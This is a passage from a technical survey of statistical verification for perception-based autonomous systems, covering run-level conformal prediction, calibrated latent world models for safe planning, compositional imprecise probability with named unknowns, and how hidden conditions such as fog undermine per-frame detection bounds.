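In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat a whole run as one data point and use the largest error in the run as its score. Runs with the same controller and independently drawn starting conditions are exchangeable, even though the steps within them are not. They divide the state space into regions and calculate a bound for each, so that one difficult spot doesn't widen the bound everywhere, and split the allowed 5 percent probability of failure among the regions.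 They then use the known equations of the car and the controller to calculate every state the car could reach if the errors stay within the bounds. They prove that, with probability at least 0.95, an entire new run stays within these states.

The experiment also used Mountain Car, but the car started at rest in the valley and the images were blurred. Of 4,000 runs, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The errors stayed within the bounds in 94.7 to 96.1 percent of the test runs, depending on the number of regions and how the 5 percent was divided among them, which is about what one would expect from samples of this size. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36 over the whole run, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds varied with time. The calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.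 The guarantee covers only runs with the same controller, starting distribution and image noise, so a change to any of these requires new calibration data.

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a learned world model. One network compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and another predicts how an action will change it. Calibration gives an ellipsoid around each prediction that should contain the true next latent state. A planner then looks for actions that keep every latent state consistent with these ellipsoids out of the unsafe set. A learned classifier, whose threshold is also calibrated, defines that set. The planner must also stay in a region where calibration data are common.

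The method is meant to guarantee that the real system stays within the safe set for the whole plan with at least a chosen probability. This assumes that prediction errors under the planner's control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support the assumption by calibrating on randomised runs with varied starting points and goals. This support is weaker than calibration on runs of the same controller, because the planner selects its own situations. That selection can cause serious failures, as with the planner that kept driving a cart into an omitted wall. Keeping the planner in a familiar region reduces the problem but doesn't make the errors exchangeable. Nath and colleagues report better safety and more frequent success than comparison methods, which supports the design but doesn't establish that the system stays safe with the chosen probability.

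### Whether an unknown is the same in two places

A world model with several uncertain components also needs a rule for combining their sets. Suppose two coins each land heads with an unknown probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that they land the same way up depends on how the unknowns are related:

| Assumption | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Both coins have the same unknown bias | 0.50 to 0.52 |
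| Each coin has its own unknown bias | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| The second coin's bias may depend on how the first lands | 0.40 to 0.60 |

If both coins have bias p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. With separate biases, the chance can fall to 0.48 when one coin favours heads and the other favours tails. In the last row, the second coin's bias can depend on the first coin's result, favouring either the same side or the opposite one.

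The last row uses the usual rule for composing convex sets of distributions. This rule combines any distribution from the first component's set with distributions from the second component's set, which can differ for each outcome of the first. The order of the components then matters even if nothing passes between them. Suppose the first coin is known to be fair. If it is tossed first, the match probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If the unknown coin is tossed first, the probability is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5. A string diagram shows the coins as two unconnected boxes side by side, which doesn't specify an order, so it doesn't determine which answer is right. Convex sets combined in this way therefore don't form a Markov category, and theorems proved from the laws of Markov categories don't apply to them.

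Liell-Cock and Staton (2025), in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, solve this by naming each unknown. A component becomes an ordinary stochastic map with an extra input for each named unknown, which needs no distribution. If both coins' biases are named a, the coins share one bias and the first row of the table applies. If one bias is named a and the other b, the second row applies. Composition collects the names and leaves their values open, and the engineer calculates the range over all values only at the end. For any fixed values, the diagram consists of ordinary stochastic maps, so the order of unconnected boxes no longer matters. Liell-Cock and Staton also prove that this method bounds the uncertainty more tightly than convex sets do.

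The engineer still has to decide which unknowns are the same. Two cars running the same weights should share a name for the detector's miss rate, just as they shared a wire of weights in the earlier diagram. Sometimes the last row of the table is the right one, because another driver can react to what the car has just done, and a single value fixed in advance would leave out that behaviour. The engineer can describe this case by using a different name after each outcome.

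Shared names can also make verification harder. An IMDP model checker can find the worst probabilities one state at a time, because it lets them vary from one visit to the next. If the same unknown appears in many states, the checker has to handle those states together. The interval tool in the taxiing study treats each estimated probability as one parameter throughout the run, which is probably part of the reason it couldn't analyze more than three decisions. In the braking example, handling each state separately gives the same worst case, because that case has a detection probability of 0.90 in both frames.

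### Bounds that are too wide, and conditions that are missing

The most common practical complaint is that the bounds are too wide to use. Peper and colleagues found that their model guaranteed the waypoint agent a success probability of only 0.036 with tiles one unit wide, but 0.9998 with tiles half as wide. The agent was the same in both cases, so the low guarantee came from the coarse grid. Finer grids can tighten the bounds, but they need more data, and the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables.

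More data alone won't meet the strictest specifications. To bound a run's errors with a failure probability of one in a million, conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. One reply is that a car rarely depends on a single frame. If the detector misses an obstacle at most 10 percent of the time in each of six frames, the modeled chance that it misses the obstacle in all six is at most one in a million. A few hundred frames would then be enough to establish the required interval.

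This reply works only if the miss rate stays within its interval whatever happened in the earlier frames, and a coarse state can hide the reason why it doesn't. Suppose one scene in ten is foggy and the fog lasts through both frames of the braking example. The detector finds the obstacle with probability 0.5 in fog and 0.967 otherwise. The average is 0.92, so a test that ignored the weather would place the detector comfortably between 0.90 and 0.95. But the chance of a crash is

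0.1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.9 × 0.033 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.967) ≈ 0.037,

which is above the "proven" maximum of 0.028. The widening step of Cleaveland and colleagues wouldn't catch this, because it covers changes with distance, and here the detection probability changes with the weather.

As with the two redundant detectors, the solution is to add the weather to the model, here by giving each kind of weather its own interval. The model would then give a 30 percent chance of a crash in fog, and the engineers could lower the speed limit for foggy roads. But each condition they add splits the test data into smaller groups.
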